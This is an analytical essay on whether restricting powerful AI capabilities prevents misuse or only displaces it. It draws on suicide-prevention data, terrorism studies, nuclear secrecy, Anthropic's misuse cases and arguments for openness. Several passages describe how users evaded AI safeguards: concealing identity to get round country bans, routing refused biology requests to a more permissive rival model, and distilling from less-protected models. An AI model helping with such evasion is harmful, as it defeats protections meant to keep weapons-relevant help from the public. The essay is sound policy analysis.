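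In a test by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs wrote better plans with one of its 2026 models than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts. METR's author says such a trial would be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define. It would also involve riskier research.

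Whether AI helps beginners or experts more affects which restrictions could work. Blocking dangerous biology questions for the general public mainly reduces the risk from beginners. A trained virologist with a university post and a plausible project is the sort of person who would pass an identity check. If experts gain the most, trusted access would therefore give the model to many of the people it helps most, and the safety of that arrangement would depend on how well the provider could judge their intentions.

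## Does restricting access prevent harm, or do people find another way?

An identity check can fail by admitting a virologist who intends harm, but even if it turns that person away, they may find another supplier. People who favour restriction usually argue that many potential misusers want to do harm only weakly or briefly, so an obstacle that delays them by a day or requires them to give a name is enough to stop them. Sceptics expect displacement, in which anyone determined to do harm switches to another means, so a restriction changes how the harm happens without reducing it.

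A restriction can stop some people while others find a substitute, so its effect depends on how many switch and how harmful the substitute is. If a share d of blocked people switch to something that does r times as much harm as the original, the restriction prevents a fraction 1 − d × r of the harm. If half of them switch to something half as harmful, it prevents 75%. If they all switch to something equally harmful, it prevents nothing, and if the substitute is worse, the restriction can increase the harm.

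### Gas, pesticides and bridges

The best data on displacement come from suicide prevention, because governments have removed common means of suicide and researchers have counted deaths before and after. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives two reasons why removing a common means might save lives. Suicidal crises are usually short, so a delay can outlast them, which lowers d. And people who switch methods may choose one they are more likely to survive, which lowers r.

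Until the 1960s, most British homes used poisonous gas made from coal. Suppliers then replaced it with safer gas. *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* (Kreitman, 1976) found that suicides by gas fell among both sexes and in every age group as the gas became less toxic. The table uses rates from the review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* to estimate how far suicides by other methods offset the fall. It also includes a case from *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, in which a bridge in Washington DC got a fence in 1986 and another bridge nearby did not.

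| Restriction | Deaths by the restricted means | Deaths by other means | Share of the fall cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gas, England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | Down 83% | Up 5% | About 8% |
| Safer gas, Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | Down 95% | Up 63% | About 77% |
| Fence on one bridge, Washington DC | Down 95% | Up 18% (at the other bridge) | About 9% |

Kreitman reported that suicides by other methods had generally increased in Britain, and markedly so in some groups. In Scotland the increase cancelled about three quarters of the gain. Another analysis cited in the review puts the rise in England and Wales at 28%, not 5%, which would cancel nearly half of it. Accounts of the British case often omit this displacement. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for instance, describes a fall in suicides with no compensating rise in other methods.

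Some of that rise was probably not displacement. Unemployment was climbing in the same years, and Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by means other than gas from 1955 to 1980. Other methods might therefore have become more common even if the gas had stayed poisonous. This makes the figures in the last column of the table rough, and more so when the two dates are further apart.

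Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates in the mid-1990s, at 47 per 100,000 people, and pesticides caused about 80% of the deaths. The government banned the most toxic products in stages up to 1997. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports 3,772 fewer suicides in 2005 than in 1995, a fall of 44%. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, some people did switch to other methods, but the increase in suicides by those methods was small compared with the fall in poisonings.

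The bans could be narrow, letting farmers go on using most pesticides, because a few products caused most of the deaths. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* cites a study of hospital patients in which three pesticides caused 75% of the fatal pesticide poisonings. In Western Samoa, suicides rose after a toxic weedkiller arrived and fell after the country banned it, but suicide attempts did not follow the same pattern. People seem to have gone on harming themselves but survived more often, so the ban probably lowered r and had little effect on d.

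Workers finished installing safety nets on San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge in January 2024. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* reports that suicides there fell 73%, from 2.48 a month between 2000 and mid-2018 to 0.67 a month in 2024. Branch's *Suicides were frequent at the Golden Gate Bridge. Not anymore* reports four suicides in all of 2025, compared with an earlier average of 30 a year.

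The study of the first year of the Golden Gate Bridge's suicide nets could not test whether people had gone elsewhere. Older research suggests that most would not have. The Los Angeles Times' *The Golden Gate Bridge's new suicide barrier works* (2026) describes how Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the bridge and reported in 1978 that about 90% were still alive or had died of natural causes. But some of them may have received help after they were stopped, which a net alone cannot provide.

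*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 reviews covering 179 studies. The evidence on displacement is mixed. One analysis of barriers estimated a 46% rise in suicides at other sites, with an uncertainty range from a 16% fall to a 154% rise. Another found that suicides rose 44% at nearby sites but fell 86% at the protected sites, so the total fell. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and most of the underlying studies were observational rather than randomised.

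Weaker restrictions were less effective. *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention* reports that San Diego spent $420,000 on a deterrent strip for a bridge, but the suicide rate there did not change. One of the reviews that Steeg and colleagues assessed concluded that banning pesticides worked better than licensing them. Trusted access to AI is closer to a licence than to a ban, so it may also work less well than a ban would.

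A new AI capability also raises the opposite question of what happens when a new means appears. *Suicide epidemics* examines three periods in which a new method of suicide spread, with separate figures for men and women. Overall suicide rates rose in five of the six series. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, deaths by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while deaths by all other methods fell by only 0.9. So most people who used the new method do not seem to have switched from an old one, although the Depression may explain part of the rise.

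### Planned attacks on other people

These results may not carry over to terrorism. In one study cited by the Los Angeles Times, nearly half of the young people who survived a suicide attempt had deliberated for less than 20 minutes. Someone preparing a biological attack has much longer to find a way around an obstacle. Suicidal people also often have a preferred method, whereas a terrorist group may care only about the result.

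In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tested whether measures against one type of terrorist attack led to more of other types. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which a change in one type of attack could affect the others. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger security at American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations.

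The model cannot rule out that kidnappings and assassinations would have increased anyway. The results also don't show that metal detectors were useless. A kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner, so r may have been well below one. Also, not every hijacker was a terrorist. Many who seized American planes around 1970 wanted to get to Cuba or collect a ransom, and a metal detector could stop them without leading them to try something else.

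The size of r matters most for the worst capabilities. Suppose a man who wants to release a pathogen that would kill 100,000 people cannot get the help he needs and shoots ten people instead. The result is still terrible, but the restriction has prevented 99.99% of the deaths. Aum Shinrikyo is a real example. It failed with biological weapons and used sarin, which killed far fewer people than a successful epidemic could have.

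Displacement is a stronger objection to restrictions on hacking tools. A criminal who loses access to one model can switch to another, buy stolen passwords or hire someone, and the victim may lose just as much money.

### Can anyone keep a bomb secret?

Restricting knowledge is harder than fencing a bridge, because other people can work it out independently. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, started the Nth Country Experiment to find out how easily another country could design a bomb. It gave the job to young physicists, three in all, who had recently finished their doctorates and had no access to secrets. They used published sources, and when they described a test they would have run, the laboratory's designers told them the likely result. After about two and a half years they had a design that the laboratory thought would probably work.

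In March 1979, a judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland, who had used public sources and interviews to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted until September, when a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article. The lawsuit had also drawn far more attention to the subject than a small magazine could have.

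In both cases secrecy caused a delay, about two and a half years in the first and about six months in the second. But neither the physicists nor the magazine's readers could build a bomb, because they had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Controls on the materials for nuclear weapons have a much better record. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no terrorist group is known to have made one. Material controls are not the only reason so few countries have them, since many that could have built a bomb chose not to, often because an ally protected them. The controls better explain the lack of any known terrorist bomb, since terrorist groups had not chosen to go without one. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, wanted nuclear weapons but never got them.

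### Is an AI model a secret or a material?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest is computing power, which governments can try to control because one Taiwanese company dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. On this view, export controls can delay a country's competitors but cannot stop the technology from spreading.

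In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that safeguards like those for nuclear material are no longer enough for models that people can run on their own hardware. They propose taxing each model according to how much it adds to the risk from weapons of mass destruction, which would encourage developers to build in protections or hold back the most dangerous versions.

A hosted model is more like plutonium in a guarded store, except that its owner can let customers use it without handing it over. Once a developer publishes the weights, the model is more like a secret that has become public, but worse in that a copy works as soon as someone has a computer that can run it. The physicists at Livermore needed years to turn published knowledge into a design. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which keeps them away from some people but not from a well-funded group.

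A biological attack requires DNA, cells and equipment as well as advice, and access to these materials can also be controlled. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse one whether the customer got the idea from a restricted model, an open one or a textbook. Screening would keep working after the models had spread, as controls on plutonium did after Morland's article. A cyberattack needs no comparable material, so preventing one depends more on controlling models.

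### What blocked users of Claude did next

Direct evidence that people restricted from using one AI model turn to another comes mainly from Anthropic, which described five cases involving biological research in its September 2026 report on misuse. All five involved people who had got round the company's ban on users in certain countries. They were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It counted the cases as misuse because the research could also help someone make a weapon, and because the users had concealed who they were or what they were doing.

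| Case | What the safeguards did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of researchers, including work to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests that prompted the investigation | The platform sent refused requests to a rival's model, and its operator returned within days of a ban |
| A researcher adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models | The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks |
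| A grant application about viruses related to smallpox | Did not block it | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Mostly did not block them, by design | The work went ahead until Anthropic banned the accounts |

The platform is the clearest example of displacement. Its developer built it to send biology questions to a more permissive competitor when Claude would refuse them, so a block by one company hindered the platform's users very little. The research continued, and Claude later gave editorial help with some of its results, so the safeguards did not completely cut the project off even from Anthropic's own models.

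The bird flu researcher also switched, but to something much less useful. Anthropic estimates that its older, weaker models mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have helped far more. In the formula, d was one and r was low. The estimate makes Anthropic's own safeguards look good, but it fits what the company says those older models could do.

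The ban by country failed in all five cases, and failed again after accounts were closed, but the filter on dangerous requests mostly worked on the subjects it was designed to cover. The filter did not cover the toxin projects, because Anthropic had aimed it at novices trying to make known weapons, and because the same research could lead to new painkillers. Anthropic concludes that filters cannot detect intentions in such work and that only vetted users should get the strongest biological capabilities. But its own cases show how hard it is to keep out people who hide their identity.

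Sometimes a restriction comes too late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on other models inside the country, so the ban did not affect it. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets also lost its accounts, but by then it had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

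### Did the strongest safeguards work?

Anthropic says it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most protected models, apart from one case of distillation. The earlier discussion of undetected misuse gave three possible reasons. A simpler one is that Fable had been on sale for less than three months by the end of August, while the report covers cases from December onwards. For most kinds of misuse, the statement also applies only to the cases that Anthropic chose to publish.

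The distillation case is some evidence that the safeguards worked. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities before it released GLM-5.3. It gave up on Fable after the safeguards spoiled the results, and its employees turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those had weaker protection.

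If this account is accurate, the restriction on Fable worked, but displacement happened anyway. Z.ai later published GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of GLM-5.3's capability came from distillation, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. But the episode suggests that the least protected of several similar models can determine how well restrictions on the others work.

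Banning accounts did little to stop organised copying. Anthropic says that when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic observed no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview through distillation, and neither model was available to the public. Withholding these models seems to have protected them better than banning accounts protected the others, but it also kept nearly everyone from using them.

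### How long does the delay last?

If every hosted model refuses a user, they can wait for an equally capable open-weight one. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months on general capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both figures are close to the December 2026 estimates given earlier. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) cited a lag of six to twelve months. The gap may have narrowed since then, but the estimates use different tests.

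Benchmarks can also make the lag look shorter than it is. A developer can train a model to do well on familiar tests, so a model that matches last spring's best model on a test may still be less reliable in a long attack. But an attacker does not need the best model. Once an open model is good enough for a particular attack, it doesn't matter that a hosted one is better.

Suppose a new model would add one expected catastrophe every 30 years if everyone could use it. Restricting it for four months, until an open model catches up, prevents about 0.01 catastrophes. After that, the restriction prevents almost nothing unless society has used the time to build defences. If the open model took two years to catch up, the restriction would prevent six times as many.

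Developers of open models could lengthen the delay by holding back their own releases, or try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested the second approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They first searched the training texts for terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

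The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about potentially dangerous biology, but about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from biology papers. The filtering still limited what the models relearned after 10,000 rounds of adjustment, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred.

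Anderljung and Hazell warned that users of an open model can restore removed capabilities. This experiment suggests that filtering can make restoring them much more expensive, at least in small models. A well-funded group might still be able to do it with more data and computing power.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, and they did well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard helped, but every combination the researchers tried failed when they both retrained a model and gave it the relevant text. They point out that a person who can find such a text can also read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might help a beginner combine 50 papers they could not have understood alone.

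The experiment also did not measure whether filtering would stop anyone from making a weapon, because its test questions were a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering suits subjects that make up a small part of the training data. It would be much harder to remove knowledge of hacking from a model while keeping it good at programming.

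The weakness could be useful for hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the sensitive texts and let it consult them only when working for a trusted user. The public would get a model that does not know the material, and that lack of knowledge is harder to bypass than a refusal from a model that does.

### What a leaky restriction still buys

A restriction that determined people can get around may still stop casual ones, as when X limited Grok's image tool to paying users and the number of images fell. The benefit depends on how difficult the harmful act is. Suppose ten people would attempt an attack each year. Nine are casual and each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and one is determined and has a 1 in 10 chance. A restriction that stops only the nine casual attackers removes about 8% of the expected successes, because nearly all of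 them would have failed anyway.

If a better model instead gives all ten people a 1 in 10 chance, the same restriction removes 90% of the expected successes. Friction therefore becomes more valuable as a capability becomes easier to use, provided that casual users cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. An open model that anyone can run with a few clicks would remove most of the restriction's benefit, while one that needs costly hardware and some expertise would preserve much of it.

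Determined people who have to find another way lose time and leave traces. Anthropic's filter blocked a single grant application, which led the company to discover the platform that served dozens of researchers. It reported its findings to government authorities and other AI companies. In a later search covering 30 days, it identified about 35 research projects associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

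Investigators get this kind of evidence only if the provider keeps records, which means also storing the conversations of many innocent customers. Banning a user can also cut off the evidence, because the provider can't see what the user does after moving to an open model. If a user seems dangerous but has not yet received much help, it may sometimes be safer to limit what the model will do and keep watching than to close the account.

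## What is the case for making powerful capabilities widely available?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight AI model to help it respond because closed models limit cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). If so, restrictions meant to stop attackers made it harder for a victim to respond. People who favour wide availability expect this to happen often, and many also worry about the power that restrictions give to whoever controls them.

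### Defenders need the same tools

In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, argues that a superhuman hacking system would be dangerous if only one person had it, because that person could break into almost anything. He argues it would be safe if everyone had it, because people would use it to strengthen their own software. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more out of the same models.

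In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that companies can use AI models to find and fix flaws in their own code before anyone attacks. They argue that if developers make their models useless for finding flaws, defenders lose that help, while determined attackers can train their own models.

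Defenders outnumber attackers, but this alone doesn't settle who benefits. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this numerical advantage among the defenders' strengths, along with the attacker's need to get through every layer of protection. But an attacker needs only one success and can choose the victim and the moment.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a simple model of what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws in a program. The program has a fixed number of flaws, N, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws, using invented figures for how many each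 side finds.

| Who has a better tool | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Everybody | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Attackers only | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Defenders only | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Everybody, and the tool is excellent | 95 | 95 | About 5 |

Giving everybody a fairly good tool for finding flaws makes the program less safe, because attackers and defenders mostly find different ones. The program becomes safer if the tool is excellent, because the defender then finds nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, where growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. So Zuckerberg could be right about superhuman systems but wrong about the models that come before them.

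The two camps are arguing about different rows of the table. Advocates of openness fear the third row, in which a restriction stops honest people but criminals still get the tool. Advocates of trusted access are aiming for the fourth, which is about as safe as the last row and doesn't require an excellent tool. Which row a restriction produces depends on how well it keeps attackers out, and the evidence on displacement suggests that it may keep them out for only a few months.

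If both sides use copies of the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps the defender, but they assume that no new flaws appear and that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. In practice, programmers keep writing new code, and a hospital may take months to install a fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations like this, which lag behind in security, and warns that attackers who replace human labour with AI could launch far more attacks.

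Past experience gives some support to both sides. Zuckerberg says that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws, but Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the research on this as inconclusive. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) says that attackers have historically had the structural advantage in cyberspace, and that AI has traditionally helped defenders offset it.

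More investment by both sides favours the defender in only some kinds of conflict. Suppose a warship fires one missile at each incoming missile and stops 90% of them. If each side fires ten, one gets through, and if each side fires 100, ten do. The defender catches up only if it can cover every possible route, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think is unlikely with missiles. They left attacks with pathogens to future work.

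### Why openness helps more in software than in biology

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing dangerous research makes people safer. This depends on whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it. Defenders also need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone exposed. The table compares several of the paper's examples.

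| What someone publishes | Is there a good fix? | How does the fix reach people? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A way to copy a building's master key (2003) | Only replacing the locks | One building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine | Manufacture, testing and distribution |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | It can't |
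| A way to fake a person's voice | Detection may work, but could mean monitoring calls | Companies and individuals change their habits |

Uranium enrichment is the clearest case of knowledge that helps attackers but not defenders, since a centrifuge design can help someone build a bomb but not a shelter. Viruses are a mixed case, because a scientist who knows how a dangerous strain works may be able to prepare a vaccine, as supporters of publishing the H5N1 papers argued.

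Shevlane and Dafoe wrote when people were arguing about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to produce large amounts of fake news. Critics of the staged release borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this comparison was misleading because AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software update can't fix. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

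That conclusion fits scams and biology better than it fits hacking. The models that worry governments most in 2026 find flaws in software, the field where Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosure worked best. However, software makers can fix a single flaw once its details are published, whereas publishing a model that can find thousands of flaws gives them all of those to fix at once.

Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. Advocates of openness still argue that one more release makes no difference because somebody else will release the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a profession that can agree on rules, as microbiologists did in 1974, but it is less useful to an American company whose Chinese competitors have already published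 something similar.

The framework also covers only security, so it is not meant to weigh misuse against other benefits. For example, a release that slightly increases misuse could still be worthwhile if it speeds up medical research.

### Putting the protection somewhere else

Even if attackers gain from a capability, restricting it may be the wrong response. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be "downstream" of the model, at the point where someone tries to do harm. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get someone's password. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. In biology, the equivalent is to check orders for dangerous materials.

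They think that trying to keep powerful AI away from most people, which they call nonproliferation, would fail and do damage along the way:

- Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive.
- If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects all the products built on it. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.
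- A society that relies on secrecy is unprepared when someone steals or leaks a model.
- Only the few companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify "extraordinary" government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with a scarce material to control. They argue that AI has no such material and that open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. They would rather fund security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and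 reward people who report flaws.

Supporters of wide availability admit that the early internet was not a smooth success. For a while, 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and worms caused billions of dollars in damage. People learned from those attacks and built better browsers, automatic updates and testing tools, which they could do because they survived every attack.

Some harms are too severe for us to learn to prevent them by trial and error. Suppose downstream defences stop 99% of attempts. If criminals try 1,000 times a year to steal $1 million, ten of them succeed and the victims lose $10 million, which a large economy can absorb. If ten people a year try to release a pathogen that would kill a million, the same defences let through one attack every ten years on average. To reduce that to one every thousand years, the defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts.

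This is a reason to add restrictions to downstream defences, since an attacker then has to get past both. If screening stops 99% of attempts and a restriction independently stops 90% of the rest, only one in 1,000 gets through. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that a government that relies on restriction will neglect screening, because the two compete for attention. They could be right, but in a later essay they say that governments have mostly failed to invest in resilience so far, and they blame slow and dysfunctional policymaking. Openness is much riskier if nobody has built the downstream defences they recommend.

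Narayanan and Kapoor may also be wrong about how much time institutions have to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly through society, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. If capabilities jump, institutions will have fewer chances to improve by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for being wrong. They recommend promoting open models "cautiously" and say policymakers should be ready to change course.

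### Using the months before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready. She rejects only the conclusion that the capability must be kept from those people indefinitely.

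Her reason is that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, while any given level of ability gets cheaper. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of GPT-3 in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government can watch the handful of companies at the frontier, but the ability to help a beginner make smallpox would be just as dangerous after a thousand companies had it.

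Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first the authorities would only have to guard enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

She therefore wants society to make the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread. The timeline below illustrates this buffer for a model that can break into hospital networks. It assumes that an open-weight model catches up after six months, which is within the range of current estimates for cyber tasks, and that an equally capable model can run on a good home computer after two years.

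| Month | Who can use it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Nobody, but tests show that it is coming | Developers warn the government and software makers |
| 0 | One developer | Trusted security teams get access and start looking for flaws |
| 1 to 6 | The developer and vetted defenders | Software makers issue fixes, and hospitals install them and practise working without computers |
| 6 | Anyone who can afford the hardware | The most exposed hospitals have to be ready |
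| 24 | Almost anyone | Every hospital has to be ready, including those that must replace old equipment |

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how fast people can work. Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals, and its security teams can protect 25 a month from month 0. They will have protected 150 by month 6 and 600 by month 24, and will finish in month 40. Finishing by month 6 would require nearly seven times as many teams. Three months of warning, if the teams used them, would add only 75 hospitals.

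Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible measures into three kinds by when they work. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance through agreements to let countries prosecute foreign hackers. Defence stops an attack from succeeding. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, which for a power grid could mean spare capacity and plans for quick repairs. A country that no longer has time to build defences can still prepare remedies, as the hospitals in the table do when they practise working without computers.

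Biology needs a longer buffer. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses at once. A government could stockpile masks in a few months if manufacturers had the capacity, but nobody can count on developing a universal flu vaccine that quickly. If the vaccine takes ten years, delaying an AI model by six months would make little difference.

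It can also be hard to tell when a buffer starts. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as close to being able to do this. The trial with 153 beginners in mid-2025 later found no clear benefit from AI. Still, it is better to prepare too early than too late, because masks and disease monitoring also help in a natural pandemic.

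Toner values the present lag between private and open models and would support limited measures to lengthen it, so her argument doesn't support releasing everything at once. She also warns that her approach may fail, and writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if several threats arrive together.

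### Who would control the restricted capability?

Restricting a capability leaves somebody in charge of it. Zuckerberg thinks the worst outcome would be for a few companies to train very powerful models and keep them to themselves, however responsible their reasons sounded. He compares AI to a superintelligent lawyer, which would let its owner win in court even when they were in the wrong if only one person had it, but would make trials fairer than they are now if everyone did.

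Governments have already shown how they might use this control. In June 2026 a presidential directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan point to another case, the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would, for example, ban open-weight models or stop researchers from moving abroad. If supporters can't name a limit, it is reasonable to expect their demands to grow.

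*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the opposing case. Toner, who wrote her essay partly in response, calls the paper an unusually clear statement of that case. It proposes keeping catastrophic capabilities from terrorists and other malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft, and building safeguards into AI systems. It addresses rivalry between great powers separately, through deterrence. This separation makes sense because threats can deter a state, which has cities and an economy to lose, but may not deter terrorists who are willing to die. The case for restriction is also stronger when an attempt is likely to succeed, since a few governments are easier to watch than a million people.

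Zuckerberg's example of lawyers is a poor model for dangers like biological weapons, because having a pathogen doesn't protect anyone from somebody else's pathogen in the way that a good lawyer can counter another lawyer. A balance of power works when people can use a capability to block or deter each other. This is plausible for legal advice and business, partly true of hacking, and mostly false of biological weapons.

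The plan proposed by Hendrycks et al. also has a weakness. It reduces the number of people who could misuse a capability, but leaves it with those who have the most resources. Suppose five governments and companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of seriously abusing it, for instance to crush opposition. Their combined risk is about 0.5% a year. Now suppose a million people had the capability, one in a million tried to cause a catastrophe each year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeded. The risk from them would be only 0.1% a year.

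These invented numbers favour openness less than they seem to, because the five have the capability whether or not it is restricted. Restriction adds only the abuse that the rest of the population could have prevented if they had it too. That might be a lot for a tool that detects propaganda or protects private messages, and very little for one that designs viruses.

Publishing a model also spreads power less than it seems to, because running many copies takes computing power, which is unevenly distributed. Meta plans to give everyone a free service and auction extra computing to those who want to pay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, rejects Zuckerberg's vision altogether. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path is "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment", and called for governments to pause the development of advanced AI.

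### What the many lose because of a few

Some arguments for openness don't depend on its consequences. If one person in a million would misuse a capability, a restriction limits 999,999 people who have done nothing wrong. Adults in a free society can generally read what they like without giving a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they include predictions of AI catastrophe among those beliefs.

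Governments have overreached like this before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In the same period, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that all such software include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive branch eventually reversed these restrictions. Encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible, as the later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out.

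Openness also helps people hold powerful organisations to account. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are sceptical about its security benefits, say that publication lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on. A researcher who can download a model can test the developer's claims without asking permission and publish the results even if they embarrass the developer.

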